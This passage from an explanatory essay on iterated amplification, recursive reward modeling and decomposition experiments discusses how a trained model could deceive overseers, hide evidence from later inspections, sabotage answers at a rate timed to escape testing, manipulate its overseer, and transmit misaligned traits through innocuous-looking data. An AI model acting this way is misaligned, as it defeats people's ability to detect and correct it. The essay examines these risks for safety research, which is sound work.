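Christiano and colleagues could also have used the amplified system as a judge. X would propose answers, H and the copies of X would evaluate them, and X would learn to produce answers that score well. For a transit plan, X would draw up the timetable and the team would look for faults. People who could not write a good timetable may still notice that one leaves night workers without transport. X could therefore produce better plans than the team would have written, which it could not do by copying the team perfectly.

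But X also gains from any fault that the team overlooks. This is the proxy problem again, with a better-informed rater. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares what the two versions would produce with unlimited data, computing power and model size. Copying leads to HCH, so whether the final model is safe depends on how a tree of people would behave. Training for approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model is trained to win the approval of a person advised by an earlier model, which was itself trained to win the approval of a person with a still earlier adviser. Predicting what this tree would do requires knowing how every model in it wins approval, which makes a safety guarantee hard to give.

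As an exception, the limit is HCH again if H writes an answer before seeing X's and then scores X's answer by how close it is to H's own. But this removes much of the reason for using approval, because X would lose points for a good idea that H had not thought of.

The damage from a persuasive but bad answer depends partly on how soon people find out. If a timetable fails in its first week, the developers will learn that their approval signal is poor. But a plan that causes trouble only after twenty years may get excellent scores throughout training, and approval would then look like the better method until the trouble appeared. Hubinger also worries that a model with an incentive to win approval may hide facts from H or make its internal workings harder to inspect.

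### Recursive reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a related proposal from DeepMind. In reward modeling, a user gives feedback on what an agent does, and a separate model learns to predict that feedback. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning on the predicted scores, so the user does not have to judge every attempt. The user also does not have to know which actions led to a good result, because the agent learns this during training.

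The recursive version helps the user make judgments that are too difficult to make alone. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on tasks that a person can evaluate. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. Suppose A₂ is learning to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so the user has assistants that summarize the plot, follow how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether an assistant had done it well. OpenAI later tried a related method, which combined decomposition with human feedback, to summarize whole books.

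Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling in place of supervised learning. In practice, though, its assistants do a different job from the agent being evaluated, whereas X in the 2018 experiment helped by answering smaller questions of the same kind. The agent can also be rewarded for a long course of action, while approval in Hubinger's version applies to one answer at a time. Such rewards would let the agent learn plans whose benefits appear only after many steps, though Hubinger warns that these plans could also be dangerous.

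The proposal depends on the assumptions that a model can learn what the user wants accurately enough and that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues support the second assumption with problems such as finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can check a proposed one quickly. A bare yes-or-no answer is an exception, because checking it may be as hard as working it out. They would therefore also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

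An analogy with logic shows what an assistant adds. A user who can check a result alone can handle claims of the form ∃*x* φ(*x*), meaning "there is an *x* that passes the test φ". The agent proposes *x* and the user applies the test. With an assistant, the user can handle ∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*), meaning "there is an *x* that passes the test for every *y*". For example, *x* could be a design for a secure computer network and *y* an attack on it. One agent proposes the design, and the other looks for an attack that defeats it. Each further level of assistance adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". The analogy assumes that the assistant finds a successful attack whenever one exists, which a real assistant may fail to do.

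The user also has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, training won't directly reward the agent for writing a sensible one, and may change the ending in any way that raises the other scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to evaluate while another looks for omissions.

An inaccurate reward model can badly mislead an agent. In an experiment with Atari games, whose results Leike and colleagues reproduce, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward rose during training, while the agent's actual game score collapsed. Continuing to collect feedback while the agent learns can correct such faults as they appear, and other agents have successfully learned Atari games and simulated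 movement from learned rewards. Researchers can detect the failure in Atari from the actual score, but with a novel or a network design, the user has to notice it with the help of assistants trained with earlier reward models. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would lead to larger ones in later agents.

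## How errors and unwanted aims pass through the loop

In iterated amplification, X learns from answers that earlier versions of X helped to produce, so a mistake in one round can enter the training data for the next. To illustrate how quickly mistakes could build up, suppose H can answer the easiest questions by lookup, and every harder question needs two correct answers from the level below. Suppose also that, at each level, distillation leaves X with 1% of its answers wrong even when the amplified system was right.

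At depth 1, X is right 99% of the time. At depth 2, H needs two correct depth-1 answers and X then has to learn the result correctly, so accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. At depth *d*, 2ᵈ − 1 steps all have to succeed, and accuracy is 0.99 raised to that power.

| Depth | Steps that must all succeed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 3 | 97% |
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 4 | 15 | 86% |
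| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

To keep 99% accuracy at depth 5, distillation could lose only about 0.03% per level.

The permutation puzzle in the 2018 experiment also had five levels, yet X ended up about as accurate as a model that learned from correct answers, so errors there did not build up in the same way. One likely reason is that random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out. A network that sees many examples of a simple rule can learn the rule despite an occasional wrong label. Mistakes that follow a pattern do not cancel out, because the network can learn the pattern too.

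In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano explains that iterated amplification is meant to prevent "intentional catastrophic actions", not every catastrophic mistake. X can misjudge the cost of a tunnel and make the transit plan worse without working against anyone who tries to correct it. But if X sometimes acts against its users, a group of its copies can fail much more often than any one copy.

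### Outvoting a faulty copy

To reduce occasional failures, Christiano proposes reliability amplification, which combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that fails less often. The simplest version is a majority vote. If three independent answers each have a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³, or about 0.3%.

In the example above, H could ask three independent copies every subquestion and take the majority answer. Accuracy would then stay near 99% at every depth, though each level would need three times as many calls. But if distillation lost more than about 5% accuracy per level, errors would build up faster than the vote could remove them.

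Copies of one network are unlikely to make independent errors. Given the same question and the same settings, three copies will make the same mistake, so a vote among them won't correct it. H can rephrase the question or split it in different ways, but the copies still share their training. If a misunderstanding fools all three copies 1% of the time, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%.

A majority vote also works only if the copies can arrive at the same answer, and three sensible planners may well propose three different bus networks. Christiano therefore suggested that three copies discuss the problem, propose one action each and vote for every proposal they approve of. If one copy is malicious, the two honest ones can outvote it, provided they recognize good proposals more often than chance. If a copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the honest copies cannot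 tell which answers are good, the vote still returns the bad answer 1% of the time.

The copies also need roughly equal abilities, since a much more capable malicious copy might talk the others round. And time spent on checking one another is time not spent on the problem, so reliability costs some ability. Suppose a round of amplification adds Δ′ to the system's ability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a round of voting costs Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Each round of amplification then needs log R′ / log R rounds of voting to undo the damage, and the system improves overall only if

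Δ′ > Δ × log R′ / log R.

For example, suppose amplification adds five points and doubles the failure rate, while voting subtracts six points and cuts the failure rate tenfold. One vote then offsets the increase in failures from about 3.3 rounds of amplification. Voting therefore subtracts about 1.8 points per round, leaving a net gain of about 3.2. Christiano thought that some procedure would plausibly meet this condition but was far from sure.

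### Inputs that mislead the overseer

Some inputs cause every copy of an agent to fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies of him could cope with that, because two of them would rarely feel the urge at once. But a clever argument for sabotaging the group might convince ten copies as easily as one. He calls such an input an attack, and he uses the term "security amplification" for the problem of making a group harder to attack than its members.

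His proposed solution is the low-bandwidth oversight described earlier, in which nobody sees the whole input. Suppose a certain phrase makes an overseer behave badly. If a different person handles each word and others work only with pointers to the words, the group can work out what a sentence means without anyone reading the whole phrase. Misleading arguments are harder to guard against, because the group would have to check abstractly whether each claim follows from the ones before it, and people may not be able to judge most arguments that way.

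Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the chance that a well-meaning person picking questions at random would pick Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits. Half the time, this person picks a random question and then picks one of its subquestions. A subquestion that comes up in many contexts is therefore fairly likely to be picked, and so fairly simple. For example, "When did this happen?" could help answer both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether an event resulted from the Spanish flu.

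If each question has N subquestions, then a subquestion Q′ that could come from questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on satisfies

μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

With 16 subquestions per question, Q′ is simpler than its parent as long as the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of the sum in brackets, which means Q′ has to leave out about five bits of information about the parent. If every subquestion does this and the simplest questions are all harmless, an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one person. Repeating the process could make attacks too complex for anyone to find. Christiano did not think this was the right definition of complexity and expected a better one to replace it.

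Developers could test whether the simplest questions are harmless. Christiano estimated that ten people could generate about two million questions a year, and that people looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. A year's work would then be about as informative as 20 million to 2 billion random questions, so he considered a set of 100 million inputs testable.

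He later added that this way of dividing up inputs cannot work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible. It also deals only with weaknesses that come from people, and distillation can introduce new ones.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

A group can also behave badly when every member means well and nobody attacks it, as in the example of the inflated YouTube views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Suppose kind, honest people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand. If none of them understands the program, their kindness doesn't affect what it does.

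Yudkowsky applies this to copies that each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. Suppose they work together to invent a way of training neural networks that depends on advanced calculus. No single copy would understand the method, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or harm.

Christiano agreed that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole, but he argued that misalignment results from particular kinds of optimization, not simply from combining parts. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. Whether agents can do useful work under that restriction is partly a question about decomposition, which he proposed to settle with experiments on simple tasks.

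But the restriction is easy to break by accident. In Christiano's example, a group first asks what the user wants and then asks which behaviour would best satisfy those wants. Each question sounds harmless, but the second starts an open-ended search for ways to achieve a goal, and the result may not leave the user in control. To avoid this, people in the tree would need a theory of which kinds of optimization cause trouble, and Christiano says none exists yet. Ideas that spread easily through the group could also come to determine what it does, whether or not they serve the user.

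*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* challenges the idea that a round of training can "preserve" alignment at all. A spam filter may be safe because it can only sort messages. If the next version can also send messages, evidence about the first version does not show whether the second is safe. Each round gives the model harder tasks and more ways to carry them out, so developers would need to establish its alignment again on those tasks. The essay does not seriously object to distillation itself.

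The essay also warns of manipulation, although its author worries far more about extracting human preferences correctly. As X becomes more capable, H depends on it for summaries and forecasts, and a summary can steer H's decision even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose H asks several copies for a transit plan and accepts the first one that looks good. Distillation then teaches X to produce plans that H accepts quickly. After a few more rounds, X might be very good at persuading H, and the tools H would use to notice this would also come from X. If H looks for signs of corruption, training may favour models that show none, including corrupt ones.

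Christiano's main answer to this kind of drift is corrigibility, the property of helping people while leaving them able to notice and correct mistakes. X could be corrigible without a perfect account of human values, as long as it knew, for instance, that people object to being lied to. He hopes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible model will help its overseers make it more corrigible. Small errors in distillation would then shrink over the rounds instead of growing. One commenter who explained this view warned that the advantage might not be real, since learning corrigibility could prove as sensitive to errors as learning values.

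### Imitation that is nearly exact

Even if the amplified system is safe, X must copy it well enough to be safe too. Yudkowsky was drawn to Christiano's scheme because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, but he doubted that an inexact imitation would be.

His example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run the program and see whether it works, and developers can use its success rate as a training signal. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. (His X is the task the developers want done, not Christiano's model.)

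The type of error determines how much safety an inexact imitation loses. If the model were just like Christiano but slightly less clever, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide transmitters in its programs. But if developers know only that people cannot tell the model's behaviour from a person's, the model could have any unwanted property that people cannot detect.

Near-exact imitation may also require a dangerous amount of ability. Yudkowsky observes that imitating a particular Go master's play so closely that scholars cannot tell the difference is harder than beating that master. A system that could imitate people perfectly might have to be more capable than them, and developers would need a reason to trust it before they could use it to build a safe system.

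Christiano agreed that developers could not rely on perfect imitation, and he proposed two other safeguards. The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer evaluates X's actions with access to X's reasoning, for example through a model that shares X's weights and explains what X is doing. The second is to search for situations in which X is especially likely to behave badly, or try to show that there are none. With both safeguards, X could make plenty of ordinary mistakes without working against its users. Christiano said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that the approach was doomed.

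Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed training about a million predictors and testing them against real people whenever the predictors disagreed, so that dishonest ones would eventually be caught. Yudkowsky objected that this would make the method a million times as expensive. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much. By then he had become more optimistic about examining the model directly.

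### Aims that training did not reward

Inner misalignment occurs when a trained model pursues an aim other than the one its training rewarded. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more copies of their genes, but people want food, company, status and many other things that used to go along with having descendants, and generally don't aim to maximize those copies. X could similarly learn to give the amplified system's answers while acquiring some other aim that only happened to go along with giving them.

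Christiano thinks the comparison shows that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how hard it is to solve. Evolution involved no attempt to prevent it, but developers can train a model on cases where the intended aim and other likely aims lead to different behaviour. They can use a system nearly as capable as the model to design those cases. He also thinks it is easier to breed an animal to be docile than to be devoted to some complicated goal, and that corrigibility is more like docility.

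A good test score shows that a model does well on average, but the model may still fail in very rare cases. This is true even if the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases it will face in use. If a model passes all of a million such tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses.

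A model could exploit this. Suppose developers train and test it on *N* questions and then use it on 10*N* more from the same pool. The model cannot tell the two groups apart, but it could sabotage each answer with probability 1/(10*N*). It would then have about a 90% chance of sabotaging no answers during training and testing, and about a 63% chance of sabotaging at least one in use. Christiano accepts that random sampling limits only the average failure rate, and that rare disasters need a separate remedy. But he regards a low average failure rate as progress, because developers cannot search for rare failures until they can tell good behaviour from bad.

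### Inspecting the model during training

Hubinger proposes intermittent oversight, in which X learns by copying, and the amplified system inspects X for deceptive or dangerous tendencies each time the developers update the system it copies. The inspection uses transparency tools, which reveal some of a network's inner workings, and inputs designed to provoke failures.

The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears, because once X has begun to deceive its overseers, it may also hide the evidence from later inspections. Deception could be difficult to detect directly, so Hubinger suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property that would rule it out. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to the answer HCH would give, and ignores the consequences of giving it, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for a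 later benefit.

The inspector is at least as strong as any system that X has learned to copy. But X may become stronger than those systems if it finds a more compact way to reach their answers, and Hubinger thinks the method needs this to be competitive. Even a stronger inspector could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. Training might also produce networks too opaque to pass any inspection, which would leave the developers with nothing to release.

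In a stricter version, which Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, X trains on the inspector's assessment as well as on the answers, so each update lowers the inspector's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If that estimate is good, this could remove a dangerous tendency before it becomes established. But training also rewards X for exploiting any gaps in the estimate, as it would with any other proxy.

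A chain of inspectors, each helping to oversee a stronger one, can also fail at any link. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) calculates such chains' chances of success using Elo ratings, which measure chess players' strength. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. In the paper's numerical examples, oversight of a system 400 points above the original overseer succeeds less than 52% of the time, even with the best number of intermediate levels, and success is rarer for stronger systems. These figures come from modeling oversight as a contest, so they are not a forecast for Hubinger's scheme, but they show how much success depends on keeping that gap small.

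### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, a team led by Alex Cloud and Minh Le of Anthropic found through experiments that traits can spread in a way people would not notice by reading the training data. This is now called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

Researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, trained a student model on them and asked the student for its favourite animal. According to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados* (2026), the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers filtered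 out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start with weights *w*, and a small change *t* gives the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jt*, where *J* is the matrix that describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by *s* = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jt*, where *η* is a small positive number. The overlap between the two changes is

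*s* · *t* = *η*|*Jt*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction whenever their outputs differ, whatever the input is about. With different starting weights, the same change *t* may have no such meaning for the student. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, the original theory covers only a single step from the shared starting point. It also does not say how much of a particular trait will transfer.

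Follow-up studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and learning a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf about 50% of the time when it saw the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training, but only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports the effect only under low-rank training such as LoRA. It explains the effect as the student learning to add a fixed push to its internal activity, which reproduces the teacher's bias.

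Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. They counted the students that assigned the favoured animal a higher probability than any control student did, where the controls had learned from an unbiased model's numbers.

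| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

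A shared base model made transfer much stronger in these number experiments, but transfer could also occur without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

The difference mostly disappeared in a second set of experiments, where the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues mostly used small models and simple preferences for animals, trees or colours, so their experiments don't show how easily a complex aim would spread.

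Iterated amplification comes close to the conditions that favour transfer. X learns from answers that copies of X helped to write, so teacher and student share a base model. If X acquired an unwanted trait, H might read every transcript and find nothing wrong, yet training a fresh copy on those transcripts could still pass the trait on. Rewording the transcripts may not prevent this, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that traits can survive faithful paraphrase.

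The effect may be weaker in practice. The number experiments used a single biased teacher, whereas in amplification H or H′ writes the final answer and may dilute X's influence on it. The experiments also measured what one student inherits from one teacher, not whether a trait grows over many rounds. Starting each student from a different base model should reduce the risk further, but it would lose the abilities X had already learned and make the method less competitive.

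The findings strengthen the case for inspecting the model as well as its answers, and the original researchers recommended monitoring models' internal mechanisms for this reason. But H would often not know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. It tries to separate the weight changes that carry a hidden trait from those that improve performance on the task. The paper reports success on seven new tasks in which its researchers had induced subliminal learning.

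## Whether hard questions can be broken into easy ones

Iterated amplification makes progress only if H and several copies of X can answer questions that one copy would get wrong. The decomposition hypothesis is that this can continue up to very hard questions, and that many workers who each see a small part of a problem and share no memory can together match a capable person who studies the whole. Ought calls the general idea factored cognition.

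Suppose a person would need a long time *T*, such as a year, to answer question Q well. Each worker has only a short time *t*, such as fifteen minutes, and sees only the question they receive, any notes that come with it, and the answers to the subquestions they ask. The hypothesis holds for Q if the worker at the top can answer it as well as a person who had studied it for a year. This requires that a suitable way to split Q exists, that the workers can find it from their limited views, and that the answers can be combined without losing anything important. In the 2018 puzzles, a hand-written program contained a method for splitting every question, so nobody had to find one.

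One argument for the hypothesis is that a year of thought is already a long chain of small tasks, in which each day's work depends on what the person remembers from earlier days. Written messages would only have to replace that memory, but as with the notes in strong HCH, nobody has shown that they can.

### Ten minutes per person

Ought tried this with relay programming, in which each member of a team works on a hard programming problem for only ten minutes and then hands over to the next. One suitable problem, from the mathematical programming puzzle website Project Euler, is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of the digits are cubes. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to make two other cubes.

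A good programmer might need a few hours for a problem like this and get almost nowhere in ten minutes. Five hours of work would fill thirty ten-minute turns if nobody had to catch up. But if each player spends seven minutes reading, only three are left for work, and the team needs a hundred players. The notes also grow as the game goes on, so later turns get less done.

One participant found that some problems were easy to pick up, while others came with a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading it took the full ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when the notes included a small, separate task. For example, one problem about prime numbers required a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write without understanding the rest of the problem.

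Groups struggled to solve mathematics problems in a relay. One organizer said in a comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that they could not tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The organizer thought the relay had given little evidence on the scientific question, though watching the players was useful for learning how to design tools for this kind of work.

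The relay is also an imperfect model of amplification. Its players work in a line, and each must understand the state of the whole project before adding to it. In an amplification tree, H decides what a worker needs to know and sends only that. Relay programming is therefore a harsh test of working without memory, but it is weaker evidence of how well people can split a question.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

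Ought's next experiments were about evaluation. A finished argument already comes in parts, so the workers only have to judge whether each part holds. Evans, who worked on the experiments, said they involved people and no machine learning, and were meant to test whether methods such as iterated amplification and debate are viable.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment in which an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim had to be at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims, supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that might undermine each step.

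The judges never saw the review or the whole argument. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was. At least four people judged each step, and the group accepted the main claim only if every step passed. In debate, the judge usually reads the entire exchange before deciding.

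Ought collected 2,722 judgments on arguments about 51 reviews. Of these reviews, 49 had enough judgments on every step to test the longest version of the argument.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims, each with quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

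In the last row, the judges rejected 24 of 25 false claims without reading the reviews, which looks promising. But Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and chose a different rule for each row. For the longest arguments, the best rule gave the most sceptical judge of each step something close to a veto, since that judge could get the claim rejected by rating the step below 23%. Under a less extreme rule, which required the 25th percentile of the judgments to exceed 50%, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

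Some evidence depends less on a careful choice of cut-off. At the 25th percentile, nine arguments for false claims had at least one step rated below 25%, compared with one argument for a true claim. So the judges did notice some bad steps. The results do not show whether the longer arguments were better than the claim with quotes, the comparison that matters most for decomposition.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Various remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a character had finished college, but they were hard to fit into a short rebuttal. The quotes were about 200 characters of text, while the context showing that they were misleading could be spread over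 a review of about 5,000.

In another case, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad its *political statement* was spreading, but the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nobody could quote the flaw, because the problem was a lack of evidence in the review. Under the less extreme rule, the group accepted nine false claims, and Ought concluded that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them. These experts were only trying to make a good case for a claim. Someone who wanted to deceive the judges could hide a gap on purpose, which is also a danger in debate.

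Ought expected larger trees to help by making each step simpler, but larger trees also have more steps at which judges can wrongly reject a sound argument. If judges pass a valid step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps is accepted about 66% of the time, but one with 31 steps is accepted only about 4% of the time. To reach 66% with 31 steps, judges would have to pass each valid step almost 99% of the time. Judges in the experiment often disagreed widely about the same step, so simpler steps would have to make their judgments very much more accurate.

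### Finding the right split

In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that finding the right way to split a problem is often the hard part of solving it. Human organizations have strong incentives to divide work well, but he thinks they do it badly.

The puzzle about cubes shows what he means. Two numbers are rearrangements of each other exactly when their sorted digits match. For example, the digits of 345³, 384³ and 405³ all sort to 01234566. Once somebody notices this, the rest is easy to divide. One person lists the cubes, another sorts the digits of each, and a third looks for a group of five. A computer finds the answer, 127,035,954,683, after checking about ten thousand cubes. A team that missed the trick could also split the problem into small tasks, but the split wouldn't be useful, because its members might test every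 rearrangement of each cube, and a 12-digit number can have up to about 120 million.

Christiano and colleagues had already replied in 2018 that an inefficient split is good enough, as long as the team does slightly better than one copy of X in each round. For example, a company that wastes half its employees' time could still be a good amplifier.

This is a good answer to the objection that the method is inefficient. It works less well for questions that the workers never find a way to split, because the gain on those is zero however often the process is repeated. Suppose 30% of the important questions depend on an insight that nobody can reach from a fragment. Many small improvements could then bring X close to 70%, but no higher. The actual share is an empirical question, and neither organizations nor relay games measure it well.

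H also does not have to find the split alone. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people solve problems, and they can suggest how to divide up a problem. A model may well produce the trick with sorted digits. This makes the objection less serious for problems that resemble ones people have already solved. But X then chooses the subquestions as well as answering them, and H has to notice if they are badly chosen.

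### Books, long documents and a million moves

OpenAI made an early attempt to break a realistic task into easier ones in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A version of GPT-3 summarized short sections of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary remained. The people who trained it could write or compare summaries of short passages without having read the book.

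To test the result, the researchers chose forty popular books from 2020, too recent for the model to have seen in training. People read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. About 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which was close to the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% received a 5. The summaries often read like lists of events, a natural weakness of the method. When the model summarized a chapter, it had summaries of earlier text as context but no access to later text, which might reveal that a minor character was the murderer.

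Breaking a question into easier ones might also make a language model's written reasoning more faithful. A model can write out a chain of reasoning that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

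Researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a version in which the model wrote subquestions and answered each in a fresh context. The second version's reasoning was more faithful by the researchers' measures, but its answers were less accurate. A copy of the model that sees only a subquestion cannot adjust its answer to support a favoured conclusion, because it doesn't know the main question. The overseer can therefore put more trust in the subanswers as an account of how the system reached its result, though the tests do not show that the model asked the right subquestions.

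More recent systems handle far larger tasks. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a model work on a text it never reads in full. The text is stored in a programming environment, where the model can write code to search it, cut it into pieces and call other models on the pieces. This is similar to Ought's pointers, except that code opens them instead of a person. The approach handled inputs about a hundred times as long as the model could normally take.

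The recursive version also helped with texts short enough to fit in the model's context window. In one test, the answer depended on comparing every pair of entries in a long list, so doubling the list roughly quadrupled the work. GPT-5 alone scored below 1%, while the recursive version scored 58%. On an easier test, where the work grew in proportion to the length of the list, GPT-5 alone scored 44% and the recursive version scored 56.5%. The model came up with its own way to split these tasks, which is some evidence against a strong form of Wentworth's objection, though searching and comparing entries in a list are among the easiest tasks to divide.

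*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case of decomposition, in which a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose each move in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs require 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system completed all of them without an error. Language models that attempted such puzzles in one go had gone wrong after at most a few hundred moves.

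Voting made this possible. For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead. If each call is independently right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

With a 1% error rate per call, about one vote in a million goes wrong, so the chance of a flawless million-move game is roughly one in three. With a 0.2% error rate, the chance rises to about 99%. This works only if errors in different calls are nearly independent, as with the majority votes in reliability amplification. The researchers therefore threw out replies that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these often came from faulty reasoning that might produce the same mistakes again.

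The result shows that errors need not build up over a very long chain if the steps are small and each has a clear right answer. It provides almost no evidence about whether models can find a good way to split a problem, because the researchers gave every call the rule for choosing the next move.

### When the subquestions lose the question

All of these results are gains in capability. The system gave better answers, and the researchers knew this because they had the correct answers or people who had read the books. A gain in oversight means that a person gets better at judging a model's work, especially where the model is wrong. Capability can improve without any gain in oversight, because a person who accepts everything a good model proposes will score well and catch none of its mistakes.

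*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition with people involved. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and recruited people online who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the questions' subjects. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. Subtasks with confidence below 0.8 went to a person, who could search the web. The model then combined the answers into one.

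The researchers tried this on questions where the model had been least confident. The table compares it with people and the model each working alone, using the majority answer in each case.

| Test | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that need several lookups (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
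| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Deception by an AI system (three tests) | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

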